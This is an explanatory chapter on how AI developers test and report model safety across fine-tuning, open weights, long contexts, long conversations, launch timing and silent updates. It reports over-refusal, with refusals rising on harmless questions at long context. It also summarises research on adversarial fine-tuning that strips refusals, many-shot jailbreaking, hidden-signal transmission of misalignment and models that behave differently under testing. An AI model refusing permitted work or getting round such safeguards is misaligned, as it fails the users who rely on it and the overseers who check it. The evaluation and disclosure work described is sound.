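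Risky financial data can have the same effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), tuning Llama-3.3-70B on such data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on MASK, a test of honesty, from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then tried to correct the model by adjusting its internal activity as it ran. One method raised the honesty score to 79.4%, but the model still gave misaligned answers 24.2% of the time. A provider that tested only for honesty would have judged the corrected model better than the original.

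The 20% and 40.7% figures are not estimates of how often an ordinary customer's model will misbehave. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect is broad but uneven, so the rate depends heavily on which questions the testers ask. They could also use the original model's internal activity as it read a question to partly predict how well the tuned model would do on that question. A provider might use this to look for weak spots before offering a model for fine-tuning. In the meantime, the property firm from the first section, which tuned its copy on friendly chats about rent, should test that copy on self-harm and weapons as well as rent.

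### What a report on a fine-tuning service can disclose

*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes checks a provider can run on the uploaded data, the finished model and the model's answers in use. Microsoft documents the first two for its Azure cloud service. If an upload contains harmful content above a set severity, the training job fails and an error message gives the category, such as self-harm. After training, Azure tests the new model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it.

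Screening the training data and testing the finished model can both miss problems. A toxicity filter will not catch examples that weaken safety but contain nothing toxic. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 generated sequences of numbers, and researchers removed every sequence that contained a number with bad associations, such as 666. A model trained on the remaining sequences could still become misaligned, though a person reading the file would have seen only numbers. The effect requires the two models to be closely related, so few customers would encounter it by accident. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* warns that a maliciously tuned model may appear harmless when the finished model is tested and show a dangerous ability only in conditions known to the person who tuned it.

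The result of a provider's safety tests can also change when the customer has changed nothing. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer was tuning GPT-4.1 mini to plan data analysis. One dataset had earlier produced a model that passed OpenAI's safety tests, but with the same settings it now produced one that failed. According to a reply, OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this. This is one customer's account, but it suggests that reports should date the provider's checks, as they should any other safeguard.

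A company that sells fine-tuning could simulate its customers and report:

- how many tuned copies it made, from which snapshot, and whether it used the public service or an internal tool
- what it trained them on (harmless tasks, narrow but risky material or deliberately harmful examples) and how many examples it used
- which checks on uploads, finished models and answers were switched on, and how often they blocked a harmless job
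- safety scores before and after training on the same prompts, including subjects outside the training data

Suppose the original Larch refuses 98% of a fixed set of harmful requests. Its developer picks four harmless datasets and tunes three copies on each. The 12 copies refuse 93% on average, and the worst refuses 81%. The average alone would mislead a customer whose data resembles the dataset that produced the lowest score, so the developer should also publish the range and name that dataset.

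It is hard to find a current system card that reports results like these for the company's commercial fine-tuning service. Companies mostly publish information on the subject in developer documentation, where readers can learn that a check exists but usually not how often it fails. OpenAI released the GPT-4.1 family without a system card, so customers tuning GPT-4.1 had none to consult. This is odd because OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework lists allowing fine-tuning among the changes that can require a new internal assessment.

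OpenAI gave notice on May 7, 2026 that customers will no longer be able to create their own fine-tuning jobs from January 6, 2027, and it has already restricted access. *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, another forum thread, quotes an email in which the company promised to keep running the models customers have already tuned until it retires the underlying base model, so an inventory should still list them.

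Those customers have also lost a way to test their models. OpenAI's guide tells them to evaluate their tuned models, but the company's *Deprecations* page says its evaluation platform would become read-only on October 31, 2026 and close on November 30.

### Testing gpt-oss before releasing the weights

A company that hosts tuned models can switch them off, but if it publishes the weights, anyone can download and retrain them. OpenAI published the weights of two text-only models in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company could not add safeguards or revoke access after release, so any test of what an attacker might do had to come first.

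Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe that test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They took the role of an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They retrained a near-final version of the larger model to stop refusing and to become as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

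After retraining, refusals of unsafe prompts fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model had scored zero because it refused to answer. The retrained model beat the human experts' baseline, which no one could have predicted from the released version's refusal rate.

The retrained models were still weaker on most tests than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its High threshold. The version trained for cybersecurity scored 3 percentage points below o3 in professional-level hacking challenges. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity even after this training.

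Wallace and colleagues also asked how much danger releasing gpt-oss would add beyond that of models people could already download. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 Thinking) scored close to gpt-oss. The researchers did not retrain those models, so the comparison probably overstated the added danger, which is the right way to err before an irreversible decision.

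The reporting is unusually open about choices and disappointing results. Wallace and colleagues explain that they didn't try to improve the model's ability to do AI research because they considered it far from the threshold. They also report that one of OpenAI's safeguards, roughly halving the amount of several biology datasets in the original training, made little difference. The model's biology scores were still about what its general ability would predict.

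Outside reviewers from METR and SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations on the method. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked urgent. The card lists the recommendations OpenAI did not adopt.

The conclusion has limits, some of which grow with time. OpenAI ran the test with the training methods of mid-2025, but the weights are still available, and attackers can now use better methods and learn from stronger models. The test also covered only deliberate misuse with severe consequences. OpenAI tested the models for forbidden content and jailbreaks in their default form, so those results provide little evidence about what happens if a charity tunes gpt-oss on harmless helpline transcripts and accidentally weakens its answers on suicide.

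### A safety card for open weights

People who publish fine-tuned versions of open models often document little. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a model card, and 376 (75.2%) had what the researchers call safety-specific fields. Popular models were no better documented than the rest.

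These counts may overstate coverage, because the researchers measured it by searching for keywords. Their terms for chemical, biological and nuclear risks include any word that begins with "capabilit", and their terms for information security include "capabilities". A card that mentions a model's reasoning capabilities could therefore count towards both topics, which were the two most common in the survey (256 and 288 models).

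Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card for open-weight models. In the part on fine-tuning, the developer reports whether testing has confirmed that someone can train the safeguards away, how little training it takes to weaken the model's alignment, and how much computing power and effort a bypass needs. OpenAI could fill in some of this from the gpt-oss test. Another part lists what the developer did not evaluate, with boxes for tool use, images and other languages.

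The card ends with a notice that its results apply only to this release. Anyone who fine-tunes the model must update or replace the card, and the researchers recommend at least a spot check of the main safety scenarios. A developer may refer to the base model's card but may not copy it word for word. This would prevent one of the easiest mistakes, which is to present the base model's reassuring results as if they had been measured on the tuned model.

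The proposal's quantitative requirements are weaker. Safety benchmarks are optional, and a developer can tick "resists role-play jailbreaks" without meeting any stated threshold. The template has a row for conversations that escalate over several turns, but nowhere to record context length. Chae and colleagues accept that developers may report selectively and suggest outside audits and checks by the hosting platform.

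The number of fine-tuned models is another difficulty. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes a census of about 2,700 derivatives of four small base models. The researchers narrowed these to about 1,300 and had a language model judge whether each README documented the task, training method, dataset and safety. A hobbyist is more likely to cover those four topics than to complete a card with nine sections, and the next user would learn from even brief notes whether anyone had tested the tuned copy.

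### Long documents

A context can become long in two ways. A lawyer might upload 2,000 pages of contracts and ask one question, or a lonely user might talk to the same assistant every evening for a month. Both contexts may contain the same number of tokens, but the lawyer's text arrives all at once and other people wrote it. In the conversation, the model wrote much of the text itself, and each reply can build on a concession the model made in the last one.

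Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that models can pick up bad behaviour from a long prompt, somewhat as they do from fine-tuning. Models still refused harmful requests after seeing a few examples of an assistant complying with them, but often complied after seeing hundreds, and the success rate rose predictably with the number of examples. This method, known as many-shot jailbreaking, became practical because companies had made context windows much larger, and a test set of short prompts could not have revealed it.

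Long contexts can also change a model's behaviour when nobody is attacking it. In *When Refusals Fail* (2025), researchers gave agents harmful and harmless tasks with varying amounts of extra text. As the context grew to 200,000 tokens, GPT-4.1 nano went from refusing about 5% of harmful tasks to about 40%, while Grok 4 Fast went from about 80% to about 10%. The agents also became much worse at their tasks by about 100,000 tokens, even when the model could accept more than a million. The researchers tested only a few models and reached them through different API providers, whose own filters may have affected the results. Still, the two models' refusal rates moved in opposite directions, which is a good reason not to apply one model's long-context result to another.

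As with image input, a higher refusal rate may only mean that the model is refusing more requests of every kind. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) includes a test that uses harmless questions with a false premise, where the best response is to correct the premise. Claude Haiku refused none of these questions at 2,000 tokens of context and 89.6% of them at 128,000, the longest context it could take. Claude Sonnet 5's refusal rate reached 78.8% at 512,000 tokens.

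A long document may also contain a harmful purpose that no single passage states. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tests this on 15 leading models. It compares requests stated openly in the context with requests the model must infer from scattered material, at lengths up to 64,000 tokens. The researchers varied length and the need to infer separately, so they could tell which one caused a failure. Their longest context would fill only about 6% of a million-token window.

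### A million-token window tested with short prompts

Suppose Larch's developer advertises a context window of a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words. Its system card reports that Larch refused 98% of 200 harmful requests but doesn't give their length. The longest was 2,000 tokens, or 0.2% of the window. The 98% is a surface-specific result for short prompts, but a carried-over result for the lawyer with the contracts.

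The team then repeats the test with the same requests inside long documents, and adds 200 harmless requests:

| Length in tokens | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 98% | 97% |
| 128,000 | 90% | 93% |
| 900,000 | 96% | 41% |

At 128,000 tokens, failures on harmful requests have risen from 4 to 20, too large an increase to attribute to chance. At 900,000 tokens, the refusal rate for harmful requests is almost normal again, but Larch answers fewer than half of the harmless ones. It is probably no longer following the task and is declining most requests. The developer could truthfully advertise 96% refusals at nearly full length, and customers would not know from that figure that the product was barely usable.

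Running the test isn't very expensive. Four hundred requests at the three lengths come to about 412 million tokens, which would cost a little over $800 if the developer's cost were $2 per million. Placing each request at the start, middle and end of the document would triple the cost. This is worth doing because *When Refusals Fail* found that agents were less accurate when the extra text came after the task. Finding varied, realistic documents and reading the failures would take more of the team's time.

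The developer should also say whether its production filters read the whole document. A filter that inspects only the last few thousand tokens would do as well as a full-document filter in a test with short prompts, but would miss most of a long document. If the team has no time for any of this before launch, it can at least write "refusal tests used prompts of up to 2,000 tokens" beside the 98% figure.

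### Long conversations

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* on August 26, 2025, after what it called "heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. OpenAI said that the safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that goes against the safeguards. OpenAI also said it was working on behaviour across separate chats, so that ChatGPT could respond properly if someone expressed suicidal intent in one chat and then opened another.

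The admission affects how to read any earlier result based on single messages, because a model could score well on those tests and still fail in this way. OpenAI later said that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, as The Decoder reported. Readers would need to know how long the conversations were and what OpenAI counted as a failure to use that figure. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes further updates, which help ChatGPT notice risk building up over time.

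By September 2026, OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra included several conversation tests. One uses difficult conversations about self-harm and violence in which usually no single message reveals the danger. OpenAI ran these both with and without "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from different conversations. This makes it possible to separate what the model detects by itself from what the product detects.

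For mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, OpenAI uses simulated users who react to the model's answers. This is more demanding than grading the model's next reply to a fixed transcript. The earlier answers in a fixed transcript may come from a different model, so Astra's own early mistakes can't lead to worse ones. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas. OpenAI describes the conversations as "extended" but does not give their typical length in its account of the test.

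The score is the share of the model's replies that comply with OpenAI's policies. Anthropic's self-harm results, described in the first section, give the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout. These measures can differ widely because a small failure rate per reply adds up over a long conversation, as it does over an agent's many steps.

The percentages of clean replies and clean conversations differ more when the bad replies are spread across many conversations. If 100 conversations of 40 replies each contained 80 bad replies in total, 98% of the replies would be clean. If all the bad replies came from two conversations, 98% of the conversations would be clean too, but if they came from 80 different conversations, only 20% would be. OpenAI could show how far the two percentages differ by publishing both, which it could calculate from the same transcripts.

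The Astra card also reports a test of deliberate attacks over several turns, in which an automated attacker probes the model and adapts to its answers. OpenAI plots the result against the number of attempts, counting the model as successful only if it gives no harmful help in any of them. The company ran the test without production safeguards, used attackers that had played no part in Astra's training, and reports an improvement over earlier models. This is fairly good evidence of resistance to unfamiliar attackers, but adding attempts does not test longer conversations, and a model that withstands a hundred ten-message attacks could still weaken after 300 messages with one unhappy person.

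To check for the weakness that OpenAI described in 2025, testers need to record when each conversation first goes wrong. Suppose Larch's team runs 200 simulated conversations of 300 messages each, and 3 first go wrong in the opening 100 messages, 5 in the next 100 and 22 in the last 100. If the team had stopped at message 100, it would have reported that 98.5% of conversations were safe, but over all 300 messages the figure is 85%.

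## Saying which tests came before launch and which after

Readers may know how long the test conversations were but not when the company ran them. If the company tests before launch, it can delay or cancel the release. It can still fix problems it finds after launch, but by then people are using the product. Results from before or after launch can go out of date as soon as the company changes the product.

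### Four dates for each surface

For each surface, a company should record the date on which:

- the test finished, including the grading
- the surface opened to the public
- the company published the result
- the surface next changed after the test, for example through new weights, a new system prompt or a new filter

The date of publication has no bearing on whether a test counts as pre-launch. In this invented timeline, Larch launches on March 3 with typed chat, voice and an API, and gains browser control a week later:

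| Surface | Test finished | Opened to the public | Result published | Next change after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed chat | February 27 | March 3 | March 3 | April 14, new system prompt |
| Voice | February 28 | March 3 | March 24 | June 2, new voice model |
| Browser control | March 21 | March 10 | March 24 | May 5, new action blocker |
| API | February 10 | March 3 | March 3 | February 24, further training |

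The developer published the voice and browser results on the same day, three weeks after the launch. It had finished testing voice before anyone could use it, but people had been using browser control for 11 days before that test finished. A reader who knows only the publication date can't tell these cases apart. The date also doesn't show that the API result, published on launch day, came from testing weights that the developer replaced before the launch.

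If a score was in the card on launch day, the test was run before launch, but a score added later could come from a test run before or after launch. Readers can use this only if they know which scores were in the original version of the card, which is one reason to keep a change log.

If a test starts before launch and ends after it, the company should call it post-launch and say how much was finished at launch, much as OpenAI disclosed that red teaming of GPT-4o's API was still under way. If a test led to a fix, readers need to know whether the published score comes from before or after the fix. Mowshowitz quotes a case from GPT-6.2, where OpenAI noticed that the models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks and changed how readily they refuse high-risk requests. A score from before that change would describe a model that refuses differently from the one in OpenAI's card.

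### Four launches from 2023 to 2025

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on March 14, 2023 as a model that could read images, but at first most users got only text. One partner, Be My Eyes, an app for blind people, tried the image input. In July, OpenAI told The New York Times that it was worried about the model recognising people's faces. On September 25, OpenAI published a separate system card for the image-reading version, GPT-4V, and announced that paying ChatGPT users would get the feature over the next two weeks.

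Most users could therefore read about the tests before they could upload a picture. But the Be My Eyes trial had grown from about 200 people to 16,000 by September, and they had been using image input before the card was published. OpenAI treated the trial partly as a way to learn about risks, which is reasonable. A report on a launch like this should give both the date the trial opened and the date everyone else got access.

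OpenAI released Deep Research, its tool for writing long reports from web searches, to subscribers on the $200-a-month Pro plan on February 2, 2025. It published the system card 23 days later, as it extended the tool to cheaper plans. In the card, OpenAI wrote that it had done safety testing and internal reviews before the Pro launch. If so, the tests came early and the report came late, as with Larch's voice mode. Pro subscribers still had to decide whether to trust the tool without seeing the results.

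More controversially, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quotes a Google DeepMind spokesperson who said on April 2 that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google still hadn't published a card when the article came out on April 9. Tulsee Doshi, who led product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google considered the release experimental and would publish a card once the model was generally available. Google published a card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release.

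Critics said Google had broken its promises. At the White House in July 2023, Google had pledged to publish reports covering its safety evaluations and adversarial tests for major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. It made similar commitments under a G7 code and at a summit in Seoul. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Nolan and Kahn that if companies couldn't keep voluntary promises like these, they were releasing models too quickly. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute said nobody would bring a car or a plane to market first and look into its safety later.

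Google's statement was about when it tested the model, while the main complaint was about when it published the report, so both could be right. Wachter's comparison goes further than the evidence did, because a missing report doesn't show that the tests were missing. But without any results, nobody outside Google could check its account. Google also didn't answer when asked whether the British or American government institutes had evaluated the model. The "experimental" label is a weak excuse for the delay if the public can already use the model. The passage of the White House pledge that Nolan and Kahn quote lists what a report should contain but sets no deadline, and future commitments could easily add one.

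OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on April 14, 2025, and said it would not publish a system card for the model. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that this was because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, replied that system cards are the industry's main tool for describing safety testing. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project argued that the model's better performance made a safety report more important.

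A month later, OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and included it in a new online collection of safety scores. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said that GPT-4.1 brought no new modalities or ways of interacting with the model and was not more intelligent than o3. This argument for carrying over earlier results leaves out context length. GPT-4.1 could read a million tokens at once, about eight times as many as GPT-4o, and a longer context can change how often a model refuses. OpenAI also didn't give test dates for the scores, so readers couldn't tell which ones it already had when it opened the API in April.

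### Addenda and change logs in 2026

OpenAI now publishes many more safety documents, some before a general release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) came out on June 26, when a small group of trusted partners got access at the US government's request. OpenAI planned to release the models to everyone in the following weeks, so any result in that card came from a test run before the public launch. The full version, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), followed on July 9. A result that first appeared there could have come from a test run after the partners got access but before the public did, so it needs a test date.

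Less than a month after the full card, the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" referred to two versions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card on updates released on August 6, ChatGPT got new versions of Sol and of a smaller model, Luna. Codex and ChatGPT Work, a separate part of the product, kept the older versions. OpenAI labels the two sets of versions July and August throughout the card, which keeps readers from applying a chat result to Codex by mistake. A month label is still less precise than a snapshot identifier, because a company could release two versions in the same month.

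When OpenAI edits a card after publication, it may record this in a change log. The log for the GPT-6 Astra card, first published on September 3, had six entries by the end of the month:

| Date | What OpenAI changed | New or repeated results? |
|---|---|---|
| September 9 | Explained how the alignment tests relate to training, and which tests it built afterwards | Mainly clarification |
| September 9 | Revised a section on models that reason about how they will be graded, removing a plot and adding examples | Mainly clarification |
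| September 22 | Corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions | Corrected results |
| September 22 | Added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Information on other models |
| September 22 | Updated some alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions | Results on changed tests |
| September 29 | Added an appendix on dots, the always-on agents that run on Astra | Information on another product |

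This is good practice, particularly the HealthBench correction. OpenAI had misconfigured the test, so Astra's published score was wrong for the first 19 days. The entry would be more useful if it gave the old and new scores, since readers now need a saved copy of the card to see how large the error was. The note about tests built after training also helps, because a model can't have trained on a test that didn't exist yet.

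However, the dates in a change log are the dates of edits. OpenAI probably ran the updated alignment tests on Astra after September 3, but the entry doesn't give a test date, and the company could have added results it already had. The log also doesn't show whether OpenAI repeated the HealthBench test or recalculated the scores. Readers can therefore see which material is new to the card, but they can't reliably tell which results OpenAI first obtained after launch.

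Addenda have a similar problem and also scatter the evidence. GPT-6 Luna first appeared in the appendix of September 22. OpenAI published an update on Sol and Luna on October 7, and OpenAI's list of safety documents includes another addendum on Luna, dated October 29. Someone who uses only Luna therefore has three documents to read, published within 37 days. The headings in the October 7 update and in the addendum on GPT-6.1 Terra give the subject of each test, such as vision or prompt injection, but not when OpenAI ran it. An addendum should state which earlier results it replaces and which still apply.

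Comparison columns can contain results from after launch, which few readers would recognise. In its GPT-5.2 card of December 2025, OpenAI gives the older GPT-5.1 Thinking a score of 0.684 on difficult mental health conversations, against 0.915 for GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI takes these comparison scores from the latest versions of older models, so the 0.684 might not apply to the version that people first used. Labelling each column with a snapshot and a date would remove the doubt.

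The contents of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card, published on November 17, list a change log first. Including one from the start is better than adding notes only when something goes wrong, but the log's dates, like those of such notes, would show only when the card was edited unless OpenAI adds the dates of the tests. The question of when tests were run came up within a week. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the models launched in ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API. On November 24, Levytam (2026) reported in *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* that OpenAI was rolling out a version of Sol tuned for ordinary chat, with better image understanding and web research.

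The Chat tab therefore had its own opening date and its own version of the model. The original Sol results are carried-over results for that version unless OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI could settle this with a log entry such as "November 24: added image-input results for the Chat version of Sol; tests finished November 19". This example is invented, but a company that keeps records of its tests could write a real one in about a minute.

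### Whether outsiders can identify the version

A change log covers only what a company chooses to record. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines how much outsiders can learn about changes after release at nine companies that offer their own models through an API (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven services that host models. Abraham and Bucknall posted the paper in August 2026 but consulted many of its source documents in May, before GPT-5.6 came out.

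Their Silent Updates Scorecard rates the nine companies on 29 questions about topics such as version names, change logs, the retirement of old models and links between safety tests and released versions. One author scored everything from public documents and ordinary API access, and the other checked whether the evidence, which has more than 270 entries, supported the scores. When no company met a criterion, they searched again for a counterexample. The work is careful, but they didn't have two people score the companies independently, so borderline scores depend on one person's judgement.

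The companies averaged 16.4 points out of 37. OpenAI had the most points (23) and Meta the fewest (8), although Cohere edges ahead of OpenAI as a percentage because two questions about chatbots didn't apply to it. The answers to particular questions are more useful than the ranking:

| What outsiders could find | Companies |
|---|---|
| Version names or dates in model identifiers | 9 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
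| A documented identifier that customers can fix in place | 5 of 9 |
| The exact snapshot used in a safety evaluation | 1 of 9, in part |
| The exact snapshot running in the company's chatbot | 0 of 7 |
| A way to match an API response to the evaluation of that snapshot | 0 of 9 |

Someone who gets a dangerous answer from a chatbot can't look up which snapshot produced it or whether API customers have the same one. This is a problem even for GPT-5, which is well documented. In its card, OpenAI reported results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while developers could request a snapshot called "gpt-5-2025-08-07". Abraham and Bucknall found nothing in the card connecting that snapshot to those names.

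Anthropic is the partial exception. Its model identifiers have no dates, but from the Claude 4.6 generation onwards each one refers to a fixed version. Anthropic also states in its card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran evaluations on the final released snapshot. But for some dangerous capabilities it reported the highest score from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Using the highest score is a sensible way to look for danger, but it may not reflect the model customers received, so a card should state whether each score comes from the released snapshot or is the highest of several.

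Abraham and Bucknall aren't quite consistent about the last row of the table. Their definitions require only that an outsider can use public information to match an API response to an evaluation of the same snapshot, and Anthropic seems close to meeting that standard for Opus 4.7. But when Abraham and Bucknall explain the score of zero, they ask for a way to verify that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind the response are identical to the tested ones. Documents alone can't provide this, because the identifier in an API response is itself the company's claim. So the zero means that outsiders must rely on the company's word that the two match, even where the company has named the snapshot clearly.

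The scorecard also doesn't measure how often companies make silent changes. A company with a low score may rarely change its models, while one that publishes good notes may score high even if it changes them every week. DeepSeek kept the identifier "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months, so a developer who tested it once and kept using the name would have ended up with a different model.

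Outsiders could repeat safety tests to look for changes, but companies' terms of service may not allow it. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking in their terms. Cohere does so explicitly. The other five restrict the use of their services for competing products, which could plausibly cover some benchmarking. Those terms create legal doubt about outside testing but don't necessarily stop a university from running a safety test. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who test in good faith and publish their methods.

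### The same model on different hosts

All four dates can be different on an outside host. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, but Amazon listed the model's end date on Bedrock as September 10, 143 days later. Cohere retired a March 2024 version of its Command R model in September 2025, and Amazon planned to keep it on Bedrock until August 19, 2026. If a company stops testing a model when it retires its own copy, the host's customers may keep using the model for months without new test results.

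Hosts can also change what customers get from the same weights. Abraham and Bucknall report that Microsoft's Azure service has a default content filter that OpenAI's own API doesn't have, so a GPT-5 model's refusals on Azure may come from the filter. Together AI discloses the numerical precision at which it runs OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but Groq doesn't. Lower precision can change a model's answers, so a result from one host may not hold on the other.

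Six of the seven hosts scored three out of four on the hosting questions, and Fireworks AI scored two. Hosts with the same score can still differ in ways that matter to a tester. Together AI and Bedrock both scored three, but only Together AI discloses precision for each model.

Replicate, another host, offers the best example of how to identify a version. It gives each deployment a hash, an identifier calculated from its contents. Changing the contents produces a new hash, and customers can still call old versions. A tester can publish the hash beside a safety score, and someone else can run the same version a year later. That person still has to trust Replicate to run the version it names, but knows the hash still refers to the version that was tested. Large companies with many filters and several models behind one product would find this harder, since they'd need to identify the whole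 configuration. They could at least publish a dated configuration number that changes whenever any part does.

### Deciding when to test again

Companies change their products too often to repeat every test each time. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, each with a different consequence:

- A capability trigger applies when a model's abilities or refusals change by more than a set amount on fixed tests, or when it gains a new dangerous capability. The company must then repeat its full evaluation.
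- A drift trigger applies when answers to a large set of prompts change beyond a set threshold, even if nobody knows why. The company must update its documentation.
- A component trigger applies when the company changes something around the model, such as a system prompt, classifier, search system, tool or rule for choosing between models. The company must record the change publicly within a fixed time.

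These rules are attractive mainly because they are more definite than phrases like "material change" in existing regulations, or the test in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of whether old reports are still "reasonably applicable". The component trigger also covers changes that don't alter the weights, which the EU's guidance on modified models mostly doesn't address.

Suppose Larch's developer shortens the app's system prompt and accidentally removes the advice on suicide. The component trigger requires a public note. The capability trigger would require a full evaluation if Larch failed more of the fixed safety tests than before, but the developer would find this out only by running them. The proposal therefore works much better if the developer also has to run a short safety test after every component change. Otherwise the developer might publish a note that reads "shortened the system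 prompt" without anyone learning how the change affected the app's behavior.

There is a larger gap when the developer adds browser control to Larch. The developer must record this as a change in tools, but a web page could now make Larch send someone's money away even if it still answers every typed prompt exactly as before. Neither the drift trigger nor a fixed set of refusal tests would then detect anything. A new input or a new power to act should itself trigger a test specific to that surface before the surface opens. OpenAI promised something like this for GPT-Live when it said it would reassess the cyber safeguards before giving the voice models more tools.

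Responsibility for testing is harder to assign when an outside host makes the change. Suppose the host starts running Larch at lower precision. The proposal's examples of component changes don't include this, and Larch's developer may not know about it. The drift trigger could catch it, but only if someone tests the host's copy as well as the developer's. The host is the obvious candidate to run that test, since it made the change.

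Developers also need to choose the thresholds carefully, and Abraham and Bucknall offer theirs only as illustrations. Suppose Larch fails on 2% of 1,000 harmful prompts, and the developer repeats the test every week. Even if nothing has changed, the difference between two runs has a standard error of about 0.63 percentage points, assuming the runs are independent. A trigger set at a change of 1 point would go off by chance about 11% of the time, or roughly six times a year. Raising the trigger to 2 points would nearly eliminate these false alarms, but if the true failure rate rose from 2% to 3.5%, a single run would miss the rise about three times in four.

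The developer could use the lower threshold to trigger a second, larger test, and repeat the full evaluation only if that test confirms the change. This requires a few extra runs a year and avoids treating every week of bad results as a new model. Pairing the results by prompt would also reduce the noise.

The developer should compare each new version with both the previous version and the one it tested at launch. Ten updates that each raised the failure rate by 0.4 points would take it from 2% to 6%, although no single update would reach the 1-point threshold.

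Companies may also learn to do well on the fixed tests while their models get worse elsewhere, as Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge. They suggest changing the prompts regularly or letting qualified outsiders keep some of them secret. New prompts make comparisons with the launch version harder, because a higher failure rate could mean the model got worse or the new prompts are more difficult. To tell which, the developer would have to run the launch snapshot on the new prompts too, so it needs to keep that snapshot working after customers have stopped using it.

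## Writing a coverage statement and checking a published report

Companies often scatter test dates, model snapshots and limits across cards, addenda and developer documentation, which makes them hard to find. A coverage statement puts them in one table. The table needs a row for each combination of surface and risk, because a company may have tested its voice mode for self-harm but never for fraud.

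### The fields

Each line should give:

- the surface and the risk, named narrowly ("prompt injection through web pages", not "security")
- the configuration and snapshot the team tested
- the production safeguards that were on
- the basis for the claim, which is a surface-specific test, a carried-over result or none
- when the test finished, and whether that was before or after the surface opened
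- known limits

Part of a statement for Larch, dated March 24, might look like this:

| Surface and risk | Configuration and snapshot | Safeguards | Basis | Timing | Known limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed chat, self-harm | larch-0224, app system prompt | On | Surface-specific test, 500 prompts | Pre-launch, February 27 | No conversation longer than 20 messages |
| Voice, self-harm | larch-0224, app voice mode | On | Surface-specific test, 300 calls | Pre-launch, February 28 | Synthetic speech, no interruptions |
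| Voice, biological weapons | larch-0224, typed chat | Off | Carried over from typed chat, because spoken instructions are no more useful than written ones | Pre-launch, February 27 | Nobody checked whether speech weakens refusals |
| Browser control, prompt injection | larch-0224, test accounts | Page scanner on, action blocker off | Surface-specific test, 1,000 malicious pages | Post-launch: opened March 10, finished March 21 | Copies of websites; simulated user approved everything |
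| API, self-harm | larch-0205, no system prompt | Off | Surface-specific test, 500 prompts | Pre-launch, February 10 | Further training on February 24 changed the weights |
| Outside host, all risks | None | Host's own filters | None | None | Numerical precision unknown |

The API line shows why the fields should stay separate. The developer tested the right surface before launch, but on weights that customers never used. A single "tested" column would mark that line with a tick and leave out the difference in weights.

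A snapshot identifier is useful only if it keeps referring to the same model. According to Google's release notes for the Gemini API, requests for gemini-3.7-flash have gone automatically to gemini-3.8-flash since October 8, 2026. Anyone who reran a safety test in November to check the older model's published score would have tested the newer model, even though they used the older name. Google writes in its guide to model names that stable models "usually don't change", which is a weaker guarantee than a coverage statement needs.

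The statement should also specify when each line expires. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings list the assumptions behind them and lapse automatically when one stops being true. Larch's browser line would lapse on May 5, when the developer installs a new action blocker, and both voice lines would lapse on June 2 with the new voice model.

The last line of the table shows a route nobody has tested, and a security team might object that this helps attackers. For most harms it helps them little, because an attacker can try the same request on five surfaces in an afternoon, whereas a school choosing a product probably can't. The table also leaves out the prompts that worked.

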